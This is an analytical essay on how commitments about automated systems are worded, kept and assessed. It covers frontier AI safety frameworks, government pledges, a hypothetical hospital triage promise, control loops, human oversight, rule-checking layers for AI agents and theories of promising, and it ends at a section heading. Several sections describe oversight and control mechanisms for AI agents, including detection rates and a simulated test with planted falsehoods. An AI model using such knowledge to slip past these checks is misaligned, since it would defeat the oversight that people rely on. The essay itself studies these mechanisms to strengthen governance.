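# Durable commitments in the governance of automated systems: how to specify them and how to assess them

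## Background: automated systems and the commitments made about them

In the governance of automated systems, a durable commitment is a promise about how people will build or run a machine or program, and it continues to guide them after the technology, staff and incentives have changed. Hospitals make such promises to patients, AI companies make them to governments, and legislatures turn some of them into law. Many must hold for years, even though a firm may replace the product they cover within months. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and lawyers have studied what binds people to their promises and how they get out of them, mostly without drawing on one another's work.

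An automated system is a machine or program that selects or carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Some are narrow, such as a closed-loop insulin pump, which reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. The pump controls a single quantity, and doctors broadly agree on the target range. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have a much wider range of uses, including writing software, answering medical questions and operating other programs. Their developers cannot list in advance everything the models will do, and learn much of it by testing them after training.

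Many systems between these two only make recommendations, but they still count as automated systems. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) reports that the definition of an AI system adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions. This seems right, because a clerk who accepts every recommendation unread has left the choice to the program.

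Developers build automated systems, operators use them, and both make promises about them. A developer can promise to test a model before release, but it will never meet most of the people the model affects. An operator such as a hospital knows who those people are but often cannot inspect the software it has bought. States also make promises to one another and to their citizens. According to the UK government, states at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 resolved to support future scientific reports on AI risk. In New Delhi, the United States and more than 80 other countries later signed a declaration on AI that the trade outlet MeriTalk describes as non-binding.

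### Safety frameworks and other kinds of promise

The most elaborate commitments come from the developers of frontier models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of the policy commits the developer to taking a certain step before going further if testing shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "if-then commitments" and describes them as a key part of the frameworks.

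OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, according to the passages quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches Critical when, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The levels are fairly concrete, but "sufficiently" is much less so, and a reader outside the company has little basis for judging whether the safeguards meet that standard.

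The conditions in these promises are no longer remote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced during 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out further tests showing a model to be over a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them in that year. It also found that developers lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking a model's abilities to that level.

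METR compared twelve frameworks element by element. All twelve describe measures for deploying a model safely. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve also provide for updating the policy, so every developer can change its commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the framework from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, since September 2023.

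A framework is one company's policy. Companies also make joint pledges to governments, two parties can write a promise into a contract, and a legislature can impose a duty by statute.

A commitment can move from one of these forms to another, as the safety framework has. A few companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish one, and four more have since joined them, according to METR. The signatories also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. California then passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The statute leaves much of the content to the developer, but a developer that does not follow its own framework now breaks the law.

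Pledges can lead to contracts in the same way. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI later signed agreements with four outside evaluators and presented them as support for its commitments under the Accord. These agreements are much more specific than a pledge to accept independent assessment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators receive access to resources such as unfinished versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires.

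Dates came later still. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. The White House wrote only that each company "will aim to" have a committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Because of that wording, a company that missed the January date could still claim to have kept its commitment, which it could not do if it missed the December date.

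The forms with the most legal force do not always last longest, as events in the United States suggest. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. In January 2025 a new administration revoked the binding federal AI safety requirements that its predecessor had set by executive order, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, so they remained in place, at least on paper.

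### Risk, deep uncertainty and missing standards

Time makes promises hard to keep for several reasons, and it helps to hold them apart because they call for different remedies.

Risk is the possibility of a bad outcome whose odds people know, and it is the easiest to handle. A hospital that has run the same servers for years can estimate quite closely how many nights a year they will fail, and can buy a spare.

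Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, defines deep uncertainty as the condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the alternative futures are or how actions lead to consequences. His example is the next fifty years of energy and transport, for which analysts can describe many plausible outcomes but nobody can give probabilities that the others will accept. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, and *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a paper on climate policy, notes that parallel literatures use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean deep uncertainty.

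Some writers count disagreement about which outcomes matter as deep uncertainty. Lempert's narrower wording is more useful here because that disagreement is a separate problem, which better forecasts would not resolve. Dobbe and colleagues call it normative indeterminacy, meaning that people have no agreed standard for how the system ought to behave. For example, a law may forbid discrimination, but several intuitive measures of fairness cannot all be met at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the statute does not settle who should choose among these measures or how.

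### A hospital's promise

A hypothetical hospital has bought triage software, which sorts arriving patients by urgency and can propose refusing someone a bed. People in the town are uneasy about this, so the director makes patients a ten-year public promise: the hospital will refuse nobody a bed on the software's output alone, and a clinician will review every proposed refusal within four hours.

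On an ordinary night in the first year, this works as the director intended, and a person makes the decision. At one in the morning, the software proposes refusing a bed to a man with abdominal pain. The proposal goes to the doctor on duty, who has until five to decide. She reads the notes, examines him, and either admits him or signs the refusal herself.

Even if nothing changes, a promise to review every refusal on time is hard to keep. Suppose the software proposes twenty refusals a week, or 10,400 over ten years, and the hospital is so well run that only one review in 10,000 is late. If the delays are independent of one another, the chance of having no late reviews in the decade is 0.9999 raised to the power 10,400, or about 35 per cent. The hospital will therefore probably break its promise at least once, a risk the director could have calculated in advance.

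Many things will change, though, and most of those changes can't be assigned probabilities in advance. In the third year the vendor replaces the software. The new version puts every patient in a queue instead of proposing refusals, and those at the bottom wait until they give up and go home. The hospital has refused nobody and has no proposed refusals to review, so on a literal reading it is keeping its promise. Nobody could have put a sensible probability on that redesign when the director made the promise, and a director who had imagined it would have worded the promise differently.

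Staffing changes more gradually. Suppose the vendor reintroduces proposed refusals, and by then the hospital has one doctor covering the whole building at night. She clears the night's three proposals on time, but she does it in the last five minutes before the deadline, from a screen, without seeing the patients.

The management also changes. When the director retires, the successor inherits a promise that she did not make and would rather spend the budget on other things. AI companies' voluntary commitments have the same weakness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that when key people leave, as some left OpenAI in 2024, no outside mechanism takes over the work. A hospital is probably better placed because it is subject to regulators and courts, but they may not enforce a promise that it made only in a public statement.

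A new law could also affect the promise. A statute might require review within one hour, which would simply make the four-hour promise out of date. But if it permitted fully automatic refusals, the hospital's lawyers would ask whether the promise still stands. The director never considered how later laws would affect the promise, whereas the companies that made pledges to the White House in 2023 had at least stated when they expected regulation to replace those pledges.

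The hardest change is in what counts as an adequate review. In the first year everyone takes it to mean a doctor at the bedside. By the eighth year the software may have a better record than the doctors at identifying which patients can safely go home, and some clinicians will argue that human review now adds more errors than it removes. Others will answer that the hospital promised patients a person's judgement, and that the promise was never about average accuracy. More accuracy data will intensify this dispute without settling it, because the two sides disagree about what the review is for.

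The director's promise has faults that Wang and colleagues also found in the 2023 pledges to the White House. Those pledges were often vague about what a company had to do, and nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies were complying. The hospital's promise does not define "review", and a patient cannot see when the four hours began or what the doctor did during them. Anyone who makes or relies on such a promise needs to know how the hospital should have written it, and how to tell whether the hospital is keeping it and whether it will last the ten years.

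## Control and governance

The hospital could build part of its promise into the triage software, so that the program cannot send anyone away until a clinician has signed. This would be a form of control, which keeps a system's behaviour near a given target by measuring and correcting it. Governance consists of the arrangements by which people set, contest, change and answer for such targets. A promise about an automated system needs both, but people who build a good control can easily assume that it takes care of governance too.

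### The control loop

A control loop has a target, a sensor, a comparison and a correction. On a room thermostat, the target is the temperature on the dial, say 20 degrees, and the sensor is a thermometer. If the thermometer reads 18, the thermostat compares this with the target and switches on the boiler, which stays on until the reading reaches 20. Engineers call this feedback, because the result of each action guides the next. The thermostat works without a forecast or an explanation of why the room got cold. It corrects for an open window and a frosty night in the same way, because both lower the reading.

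The hospital's lock on refusals is the same kind of loop. Its target is that no refusal takes effect without a clinician's signature. When the software proposes refusing a bed to the man with abdominal pain, the lock checks his record for a signature, finds none and holds the refusal until the doctor signs. If the code is sound and staff have no other way to turn a patient away, the lock will work the same way in its tenth year as in its first, whoever is director by then. But the director promised that refusals would be reviewed, and the lock checks only that they are signed. It responds the same way whether the doctor examined the man for twenty minutes or signed from her screen without opening his notes.

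Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of how systems respond to feedback), stated a general limit on what feedback loops can do, called the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different states a thing can be in. If a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different results, and at least one of them is off target. To cancel every disturbance, a regulator therefore needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances.

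Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives this as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(E) is the variety left in the outcome, V(D) the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, and K the variety the system absorbs passively. Suppose a room faces eight kinds of weather, its heater can only be on or off, and its thick walls halve the number of kinds that matter indoors. Measured in bits, V(E) is at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so at least two indoor temperatures remain possible.

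Simple regulators can still do well in favorable surroundings. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a fairly complex environment. The lock also has two responses, hold and release. These are enough for a target about signatures, but far too few for one such as "nobody goes home who needed a bed", because patients can need a bed in hundreds of ways that leave the signature field unchanged. A regulator must also respond in time. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) cites Norbert Wiener's early work on feedback for the point that lag degrades control.

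### What the loop leaves out

A person, not the thermostat, chose 20 degrees. If the people in the room disagree about the setting, they have to sort it out among themselves.

The lock leaves people the same work, and more of it. The director chose one signature as the target, but could have chosen two signatures or a bedside examination. A patient who believes the doctor never opened his notes needs somewhere to complain, because the lock has no input for complaints. If he dies at home, someone has to answer to his family, who are unlikely to be satisfied that his record was signed. When the vendor redesigns the software, someone needs the authority to rewrite the rule. Governance consists of setting the target, hearing objections, answering for results and changing the rule.

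*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) instead defines governance for sociotechnical systems, which are made up of people, organisations and the software agents that act for them. Governance, in this definition, is how the agents operate and interact to meet the aims of the whole system while serving their users' needs. Singh argues that it is needed because nobody can write constraints that are both inflexible and effective in complex settings. The lock, for example, is inflexible but not very effective, since a doctor in a hurry can satisfy it in a second.

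*Moving inside or outside?* (Smith and Stirling, 2006), a working paper on sustainable technology, contrasts two pictures of the people who govern. In "steering as management" they stand outside the technology and adjust it, while in "steering as politics" they are inside the system, depend on it and disagree about what it is for. The paper presents these as ideal types and accepts that practice mixes them. The managerial picture works well enough while everyone agrees on what they are managing. Its weakness is that the people whose help a change requires often benefit from the existing arrangement, as the builders of gas-fired power stations do in an energy system. Similarly, the hospital needs its vendor's engineers to tighten the lock, but the vendor may prefer software that clears patients quickly.

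### Preventing violations and responding to them

Computer scientists study normative multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact under shared rules called norms. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) divides the ways of implementing norms into regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and enforcement, which leaves them possible but detects and responds to them. The lock regiments the hospital's promise about signatures, while a manager who disciplines staff for unsigned refusals would be enforcing it.

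Enforcement can have several layers, with each rule applying when someone breaks the one before it. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a train passenger, who ought to buy a ticket before boarding. A passenger who boards without one ought to pay a fine, and the guard ought to remove from the train anyone who refuses to pay.

*Governing Governance* points out that regimentation, though it looks stronger than enforcement, presupposes a barrier that can be built and leaves no room for emergencies, such as when a driver has good reason to exceed the speed limit. Suppose a coach crash fills the hospital and the only doctor on duty is operating. The software proposes sending home a man with a sprained wrist and everyone on the ward agrees, but the lock blocks the discharge because no one available is authorized to sign. Under enforcement, the senior nurse could send him home and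 the hospital would review the decision in the morning. Enforcement would also let a tired nurse discharge a patient without authorization on an ordinary night, and the lock exists to prevent that.

Some duties also cannot be regimented at all. Software can hold back a refusal indefinitely, but it cannot make a doctor turn up within four hours. It could protect the patient by admitting him automatically when the time runs out, but the hospital would still have broken its promise of a review. For that part of the promise, the hospital has to notice when a review is late, find out why and do something about it.

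*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes how norms are created, then enforced, then internalised, when agents begin to use them in their own decisions. A software lock may well hinder internalisation. Doctors who have never been able to refuse a patient without signing have had little reason to think about why they sign, and if a new version of the software drops the lock, they may not keep signing out of habit.

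### Oversight and the person in the loop

Laws and standards on AI often require "human oversight" without defining it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviewed how managers and AI researchers use "control" and "oversight" and proposed a distinction. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight reviews what a system has done, or takes place at the level of policy, and it works through detection, remedy and incentives. The lock is a control, while a monthly review of a sample of refusals or a patient's right to appeal to a person would be oversight. Oversight meant to prevent failures needs a control to act through, because detecting a bad pattern does not stop it.

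Manheim and Homewood place both control and oversight under governance, which makes sense for an organisation that uses control as one of its tools. They say control requires either that somebody has defined in advance what the system may do or that a person can judge it in real time. A fuel injector pump runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but it meets the first condition because engineers can describe the pump and everything that may happen to it. They think it is far from clear that anyone can achieve robust control of frontier AI systems.

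When designers cannot define the limits in advance, they usually add a person, but this often achieves little. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include people only as a formality, so their judgement cannot affect the outcome. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes how a military operator in an automated weapon's chain of decisions knows only what the system shows her, has little time, and tends to accept what it proposes. The hospital's night doctor in the third year, who clears three proposals from a screen in the last five minutes, is in much the same position.

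The debate over meaningful human control began with autonomous weapons and the worry that nobody would be responsible for the harm they did. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for such control, building on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, applies these conditions to medicine.

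Tracking requires the system to respond, in a way people can verify, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If the man with abdominal pain lives alone and has no telephone, that is a reason to keep him in overnight. If the hospital's software and doctor would together have refused him anyway, they fail to track that reason. Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to a proper moral understanding held by at least one person who designed or uses it. That condition fails if the vendor's engineers understand the model but don't know what a refusal means for a patient, and the doctor understands her patients but doesn't know what the model ignores.

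*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic control theory, which looks at the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons, so a doctor can have her finger on the button and lack meaningful control. This account improves on simply adding a person, but somebody has to decide which reasons matter before anyone can test for tracking. *Many roads lead to Rome* observes that settling whose moral reasons are relevant, and which ones, amounts to settling the norms the system is to follow.

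### Why governance does not reduce to control

Someone might still hope to handle all of this with better loops. The argument that it cannot be done runs as follows:

1. A control loop needs a target.
2. Whether the target is a good one is not among the things the loop measures.
3. People sometimes disagree about whether it is a good one in ways that more facts would not resolve.
4. In those cases, some process other than the loop has to settle the target.

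A control loop needs a target, but it probably cannot measure whether that target is suitable. When a thermostat set to 20°C reads 20°C, the room matches the setting, but the reading doesn't show whether 20°C is too cold for an old man in the room. An engineer could add a sensor for his skin temperature, but that would create a new loop with its own target, and the same question would apply to that target.

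The dispute is over whether people can still disagree once they know the facts. Dobbe and colleagues separate normative indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard, from normative uncertainty, where the system has yet to learn something about its environment that it needs to act well. More data helps with uncertainty. Much research on value alignment, the attempt to build systems that learn what people value, treats the whole problem as uncertainty, on the assumption that people already have preferences that a machine can infer from their behaviour.

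Dobbe and colleagues trace that assumption to epistemicism, a position about vague words. Epistemicists think there is an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, but that we don't know it. Others think no such boundary exists in the world, and a third group thinks the boundary depends on the community using the word. According to Dobbe and colleagues, each group favours a different kind of feedback. Epistemicists favour learning preferences, those who think no boundary exists favour the right to reject a system outright, and those who look to the community favour checking that outcomes are equitable. Dobbe and colleagues argue that none of these is enough alone.

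The dispute over the hospital's review in the eighth year is of this kind. Neither side would change its position even if a perfect study found that the software wrongly sends home two patients in a hundred and the doctors three.

The argument needs only the premise that people still disagree when somebody has to act, which is weaker than the premise it uses. An epistemicist can answer that one side is mistaken about what matters, and that enough inquiry would show which. Even if that is so, the hospital has to decide who reviews tonight's refusals before anyone has completed the inquiry. If a system learned the answer from preferences, someone would also have to choose whose preferences it learned from, such as the patients', the doctors' or the taxpayers'.

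This conclusion does not require the other process to be democratic, or even sensible. For a thermostat in a house with one occupant, the process is one person turning a dial. Dobbe and colleagues want much more than this. They adopt the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that dissent is the form of feedback peculiar to modern democracies, because it signals that a law or a design needs amending or rejecting. They define dissent as deliberate feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the basis on which people had agreed.

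Unlike a temperature reading, a complaint can be evidence that the target itself no longer fits the promise. Suppose the redesigned triage software leaves patients in a queue until they give up, and a daughter writes to the hospital that her father was effectively refused a bed. The lock registers nothing, because it received no refusal. Her letter reveals the problem, but the hospital can respond only if someone there reads letters and has the authority to act on them.

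Dobbe and colleagues define a developer's commitment as a pledge to stakeholders about how a system is intended to operate, and they identify a dilemma at each stage of building the system. When developers frame the problem, they must include enough people for the result to be legitimate and still reach a decision. When they choose what the model represents, they can leave out something that matters, such as whether a patient lives alone, or distort something they include, such as by using postcode as a proxy for poverty. They must verify that the system meets its specification and validate that it works on the ward, where it may fail despite passing every test. Once the system is running, the people it affects need to be able to leave it or be heard. Being heard matters more in a town with one hospital, because few patients can leave.

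Under the framework, developers should keep open the option of not building the system if dissent persists and nobody can reach agreement. The framework gives much better guidance on where to seek views than on how to decide. Objectors may contradict one another, and the hospital still needs a rule for ending the discussion.

### Controllers that revise their targets

Some controllers change their own rules. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a program that supervises a multi-agent system. The program detects and penalizes violations of the system's norms, and checks whether the system is meeting its overall objectives. It then uses this information to decide whether and how to revise the norms. A similar program in a hospital could shorten the limit on waiting times to three hours if patients often deteriorated in the fourth.

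This is an advance on a fixed rule, and it shifts the boundary between control and governance because the program now sets a limit that managers used to set. But the objective used to evaluate the limit, such as fewer patients deteriorating, still came from outside the program. A program that also revised its objective would need a further measure to revise it by, so however many loops engineers add, the top one has a target that it does not assess.

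A subtler reply comes from second-order cybernetics, a later branch of the field that applies feedback to the practice of designing and regulating systems, so that the people who set the targets are also part of the loop. Dobbe and colleagues embrace this tradition and describe their own proposals as cybernetic. Whether it refutes the argument depends on how broadly one defines "control". If a loop can include patients who object, managers who must answer them and a procedure for changing the aim, then governance is a kind of control, but the hospital still has to provide for each of these tasks. "Control" keeps its narrower meaning here because promising what a lock can do is different from promising what a complaints procedure can do.

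### Institutional rules in code

In 2026 several groups built rules like those institutions use into software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robots. When the agent proposes an action, a separate layer allows, modifies or denies it, or refers it to a person. The layer also monitors the robot as it moves, and can pause it or return it to a safe state. The rules are kept in a file that people can inspect, and they vary with the setting. For example, a robot may have to grip more gently when people share its workspace.

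In simulation, with one type of robot arm on a mobile base, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. The design routed every request through the checks, and an audit of the logs found none that had bypassed them, so the checks must have let the remaining 3.8 per cent through. The layer detected 61.3 per cent of violations that arose during a movement, and only 24.8 per cent of the cases in which a person came too close.

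The 61.3 per cent figure gives little indication of how a real robot would perform, because the researchers set the detector's sensitivity, at an average of 60 per cent across the simulated settings. When they varied the sensitivity from zero to its maximum, detection rose from zero to 96.4 per cent. A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms, so whoever chooses the setting decides how many missed violations to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions. That choice is a target set outside the layer. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that governance of this kind can be no better than its policies. They expect safety engineers to write the policies, partly from existing standards, and to refine them using the logs.

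Salfeld-Nebgen's *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that institutions mostly leave the reasoning of doctors and judges alone but demand independent evidence at the moment of a serious act. In his model, called institutional attestation, an AI agent can plan freely but cannot carry out certain actions itself. It declares its intended action and receives an identifying number for that one act. It then collects signed statements from independent sources, each bearing the number and an expiry time. A central program checks the signatures, applies a fixed policy and refuses by default. The program records every decision in a log that outsiders can re-verify and that nobody can alter undetected.

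In one of his examples, an agent needs two confirmations before it can prescribe a controlled drug. The drug-interaction service must confirm that the drug is safe with the patient's other medicines, and the licensing register must confirm that the prescriber's licence is valid. Such a scheme could close the gap that the signature left at the hospital. The staff system would attest that the doctor was on duty, and a bedside terminal would attest that she had been there within the hour. The loop would then distinguish situations that the lock could not, as Ashby's law requires.

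Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits to his model. It governs only the actions that an organisation has decided are high-risk. A signature proves that a source made a statement, but the statement may still be false. An agent could also reach a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate. The model doesn't ensure that the policy itself is correct, either. His sample policy permits a prescription only if the patient is at least 18, so a children's ward would need the policy's author to change that rule. He offers a proof of concept and worked examples, so it is unknown how the scheme would perform in a working hospital.

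The best evidence that coded rules can outlast the agents they govern comes from *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026), a preprint from a small company. It describes a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants are programs, with a central ledger that accepts or refuses everything they try to do. The researchers named five properties in advance, including that the ledger would never accept a false claim of finished work. They then disabled parts of the inhabitants' minds, gave them false information and replaced them entirely with a language model. All five properties held, even though output collapsed in some runs. The language model made 2,581 claims of completed work, and none was false. The ledger also refused thousands of attempts by inhabitants acting on one planted falsehood.

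This is encouraging for a hospital that expects to replace its software several times in ten years. But the result is small, with only three runs per condition in one invented world, and no agent was trying to get around the ledger. The same settlement also shows that a procedure can run exactly as written and still do harm. In an earlier part of the study, a tribunal with fixed rules of evidence decided who or what had caused mine collapses. In 107 cases of real sabotage, it blamed an innocent party 44 times. After the researchers changed one rule about what the evidence recorded, it did so four times. They could see the fault because the simulation recorded the true cause of every collapse. The hospital has no such record, and the question of what a review is for may have no true answer.

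### A promise meets a new case

Control can make a particular act reliable. If the lock works and the attestations are honest, the hospital can be nearly certain that no refusal goes out tonight unless a doctor has been at the bedside, whatever the staff think of the promise.

Once the daughter's letter has arrived, someone has to decide whether leaving her father in the queue until he gave up counts as refusing him a bed. The hospital might ask what patients understood by the promise and what the director was trying to protect them from. If it decides that this was a refusal, the engineers can change the lock so that the software cannot leave anyone at the bottom of the queue for more than three hours without alerting a clinician. Without that change, applying the ruling would depend on the night staff remembering it. If nobody had made the ruling, the lock's log would still show no unsigned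 refusals.

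## What a commitment is, and what it is not

The daughter who wrote to the hospital believed it owed her father a decision made by a doctor. Whether she was right depends on what kind of statement the director had made.

A commitment is an undertaking by one party, the committer, to another, the beneficiary, that rules out some of the committer's later options unless someone entitled to release the committer does so. The committer can still physically take those options. After the director's promise, the hospital can still turn a man away without a review, but it now wrongs him by doing so. The software lock, by contrast, makes an unsigned refusal impossible, but a hospital that had installed one without telling anybody could later remove it without breaking its word to any patient.

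### Five sentences that fall short of a promise

Suppose the software proposes refusing a woman a bed at midnight, and the doctor reaches her at six in the morning. What she can complain of depends on which notice the hospital had put up in the waiting room:

- "We expect a clinician to review every proposed refusal within four hours."
- "We intend to have a clinician review every proposed refusal within four hours."
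- "Our goal is for a clinician to review every proposed refusal within four hours."
- "It is our policy that a clinician reviews every proposed refusal within four hours."
- "The law requires a clinician to review every proposed refusal within four hours."

When a clinic's managers post a notice that begins "We expect", they are making a prediction. A patient can complain that they made it carelessly, or left it on the wall after they knew it was wrong, but the notice gives her no grounds to complain that the doctor was two hours late. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in the computer science paper *A static Theory of Promises*, observe that people can judge a prediction without looking at anything its author does. They make a similar point about statements of fact, with the example of an employee who tells his employer that he will be away tomorrow with flu. If he wakes up well, he can go to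 work, and nobody will accuse him of breaking his word.

People can sincerely intend to do something and later change their minds. If the managers had already cut the night rota when they put up the notice, she can call them dishonest. If they meant what it said but changed their minds last week, she can complain only that they forgot to take it down.

If the hospital has set a goal, she can complain that it did not try. A hospital that reviews 97 per cent of refusals on time and is hiring more doctors can answer that complaint well. The January deadline in the White House accord is a goal of this kind, because it is worded as "will aim to".

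A policy is a rule that an organisation makes for its own staff and can rewrite. If a hospital's policy is that a doctor sees every patient within four hours, a patient who waits longer can complain that the doctor broke it. But if the managers had already changed the limit to eight hours, she can object only that nobody told her. Safety frameworks are hard to classify because developers publish them to reassure outsiders but keep the right to revise them. The dispute over Anthropic's changes to its framework is partly about whether the reassurance or the right to revise matters more.

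The legal requirement gives her a stronger complaint, which she can take to a regulator or a court. But the hospital didn't make a commitment to her by telling her about the law. The legislature created the duty and can repeal it without asking either of them.

If the hospital had promised, she could complain that the review was late without having to show that anyone was careless, insincere or idle. The hospital might have a good excuse, such as a coach crash, but it would owe her that excuse.

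The wording does not always show which kind of statement someone has made. A director who tells a frightened patient "we expect so, you can count on it" has probably made a promise. Bergstra and Burgess go further and count any intention as a promise once its holder has made it known to someone else, so they would count the "we intend" notice as a promise too. They use "commitment" for the settled private decision that comes before a promise. A private decision gives a patient no grounds for complaint, so "commitment" keeps its other meaning here.

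### Why a promise binds

It is not obvious how a director can create a duty by saying a sentence. David Hume found this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation (*Promises*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Liberman (2020) sorts the theories with the most support today into three groups, which explain the duty by the expectations a promise creates, a power to bind oneself, or a social practice.

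T. M. Scanlon's theory bases obligations on expectations. Suppose A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be sure of it. A intends to give B that assurance and has good reason to think he has succeeded, and each knows that the other understands all this. A must then do it unless he has a special justification or B consents to his not doing it. Scanlon derives this principle from a more general duty not to manipulate people unfairly. On this view, a hospital that lets patients count on a doctor coming and then sends none treats them much as a liar would.

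Joseph Raz thinks that people can bind themselves directly. He calls this a normative power, an ability to change one's own duties by an act intended to change them, and thinks people have it because it is valuable to have. For example, a hospital that can bind itself can win the cooperation of people who would otherwise stay away. Raz also thinks that a promise gives the promiser both a reason to do the promised thing and an "exclusionary" reason to disregard most of the considerations against doing it. A hospital that has made a promise should therefore not weigh the night doctor's tiredness or a tight budget against keeping it.

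For Hume and John Rawls, promising is possible only within a social practice, much as nobody can hit a home run without the rules of baseball. Rawls holds that a person must do his part in an institution if it is just and he has willingly taken its benefits, so someone who makes a promise and then breaks it is a free rider. Hume gives a more psychological explanation, in which people see how useful the practice is and in time come to feel that breaking a promise is wrong. Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, notes that practice theorists agree with Raz that the ability to promise rests on the value of having it, but disagree with him about what that value is.

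The theories give different answers about a promise that nobody relied on. Suppose the previous management broke every promise it made, and no one in the town believes the new director's promise. Scanlon discusses such a case, that of a "profligate pal" whose friends have stopped believing him. Without an expectation, it is hard to see how his principle applies. If it doesn't, the worst promise-breakers are the least bound by their promises, which can't be right. Raz and Rawls avoid this result, because the director has used the power of promising, or the practice, whether or not anyone believed her.

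Expectation theorists disagree about a milder version of the case, in which a man in the town believes the director but does nothing differently as a result. For Scanlon, the director wrongs him just by disappointing that belief. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promiser, and on a view like hers, the man is wronged only if he has also lost something.

Practice theories do not easily explain who is wronged by a broken promise. If reneging damages the institution of promising, it injures everyone who uses that institution, yet the obvious person to complain is the patient who waited. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes the rival view as one on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations are disappointed. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that this view is circular. Patients expect a review because they think the hospital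 has a duty to provide one, but on Scanlon's account it has that duty only because they expect the review. Kolodny and Wallace therefore combine the two approaches. On their account, people trust a promise because of the practice, and they are the ones with a grievance because their trust was disappointed. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, changes the content of the promiser's assurance. The director assures patients that the hospital now has a duty to them, without forecasting what it will do.

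Any account of why promises bind has more difficulty with beneficiaries who are not yet born. Suppose a hospital's director makes a ten-year promise to patients and posts it on a notice. A girl born in the sixth year comes to the hospital at age three. She did not exist when the director made the promise, and she is too young to expect anything from it. A follower of Scanlon, who bases the duty to keep a promise on the expectations it creates, could point to her parents' expectations, or say that the hospital repeats its promise every day the notice stays up. But then the hospital could end its obligation to her by taking the notice down before she was born, and a ten-year promise should rule that out.

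It is also unclear how someone who does not exist could receive a right. Stephen Darwall holds that a promise takes effect only if the other person accepts it, or at least does not reject it. Hallie Liberto replies to such views that acceptance can come after the duty has begun. Albrecht proposes that the promiser can accept on behalf of someone he is already responsible for, as parents do when they promise a small child an education. That seems fine for parents, but a hospital that accepted its own promise on the girl's behalf would also decide whether to release itself. The practice theory explains this case best, provided that the practice covers promises to future people, as it often seems to when public institutions make promises.

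None of the theories explains both cases on its own. Someone drafting a public promise can avoid relying on any one theory by making the promise in plain words, where people will hear it and can count on it, and by naming an outsider to hold it for those who cannot yet hold it themselves.

### Promises without obligations

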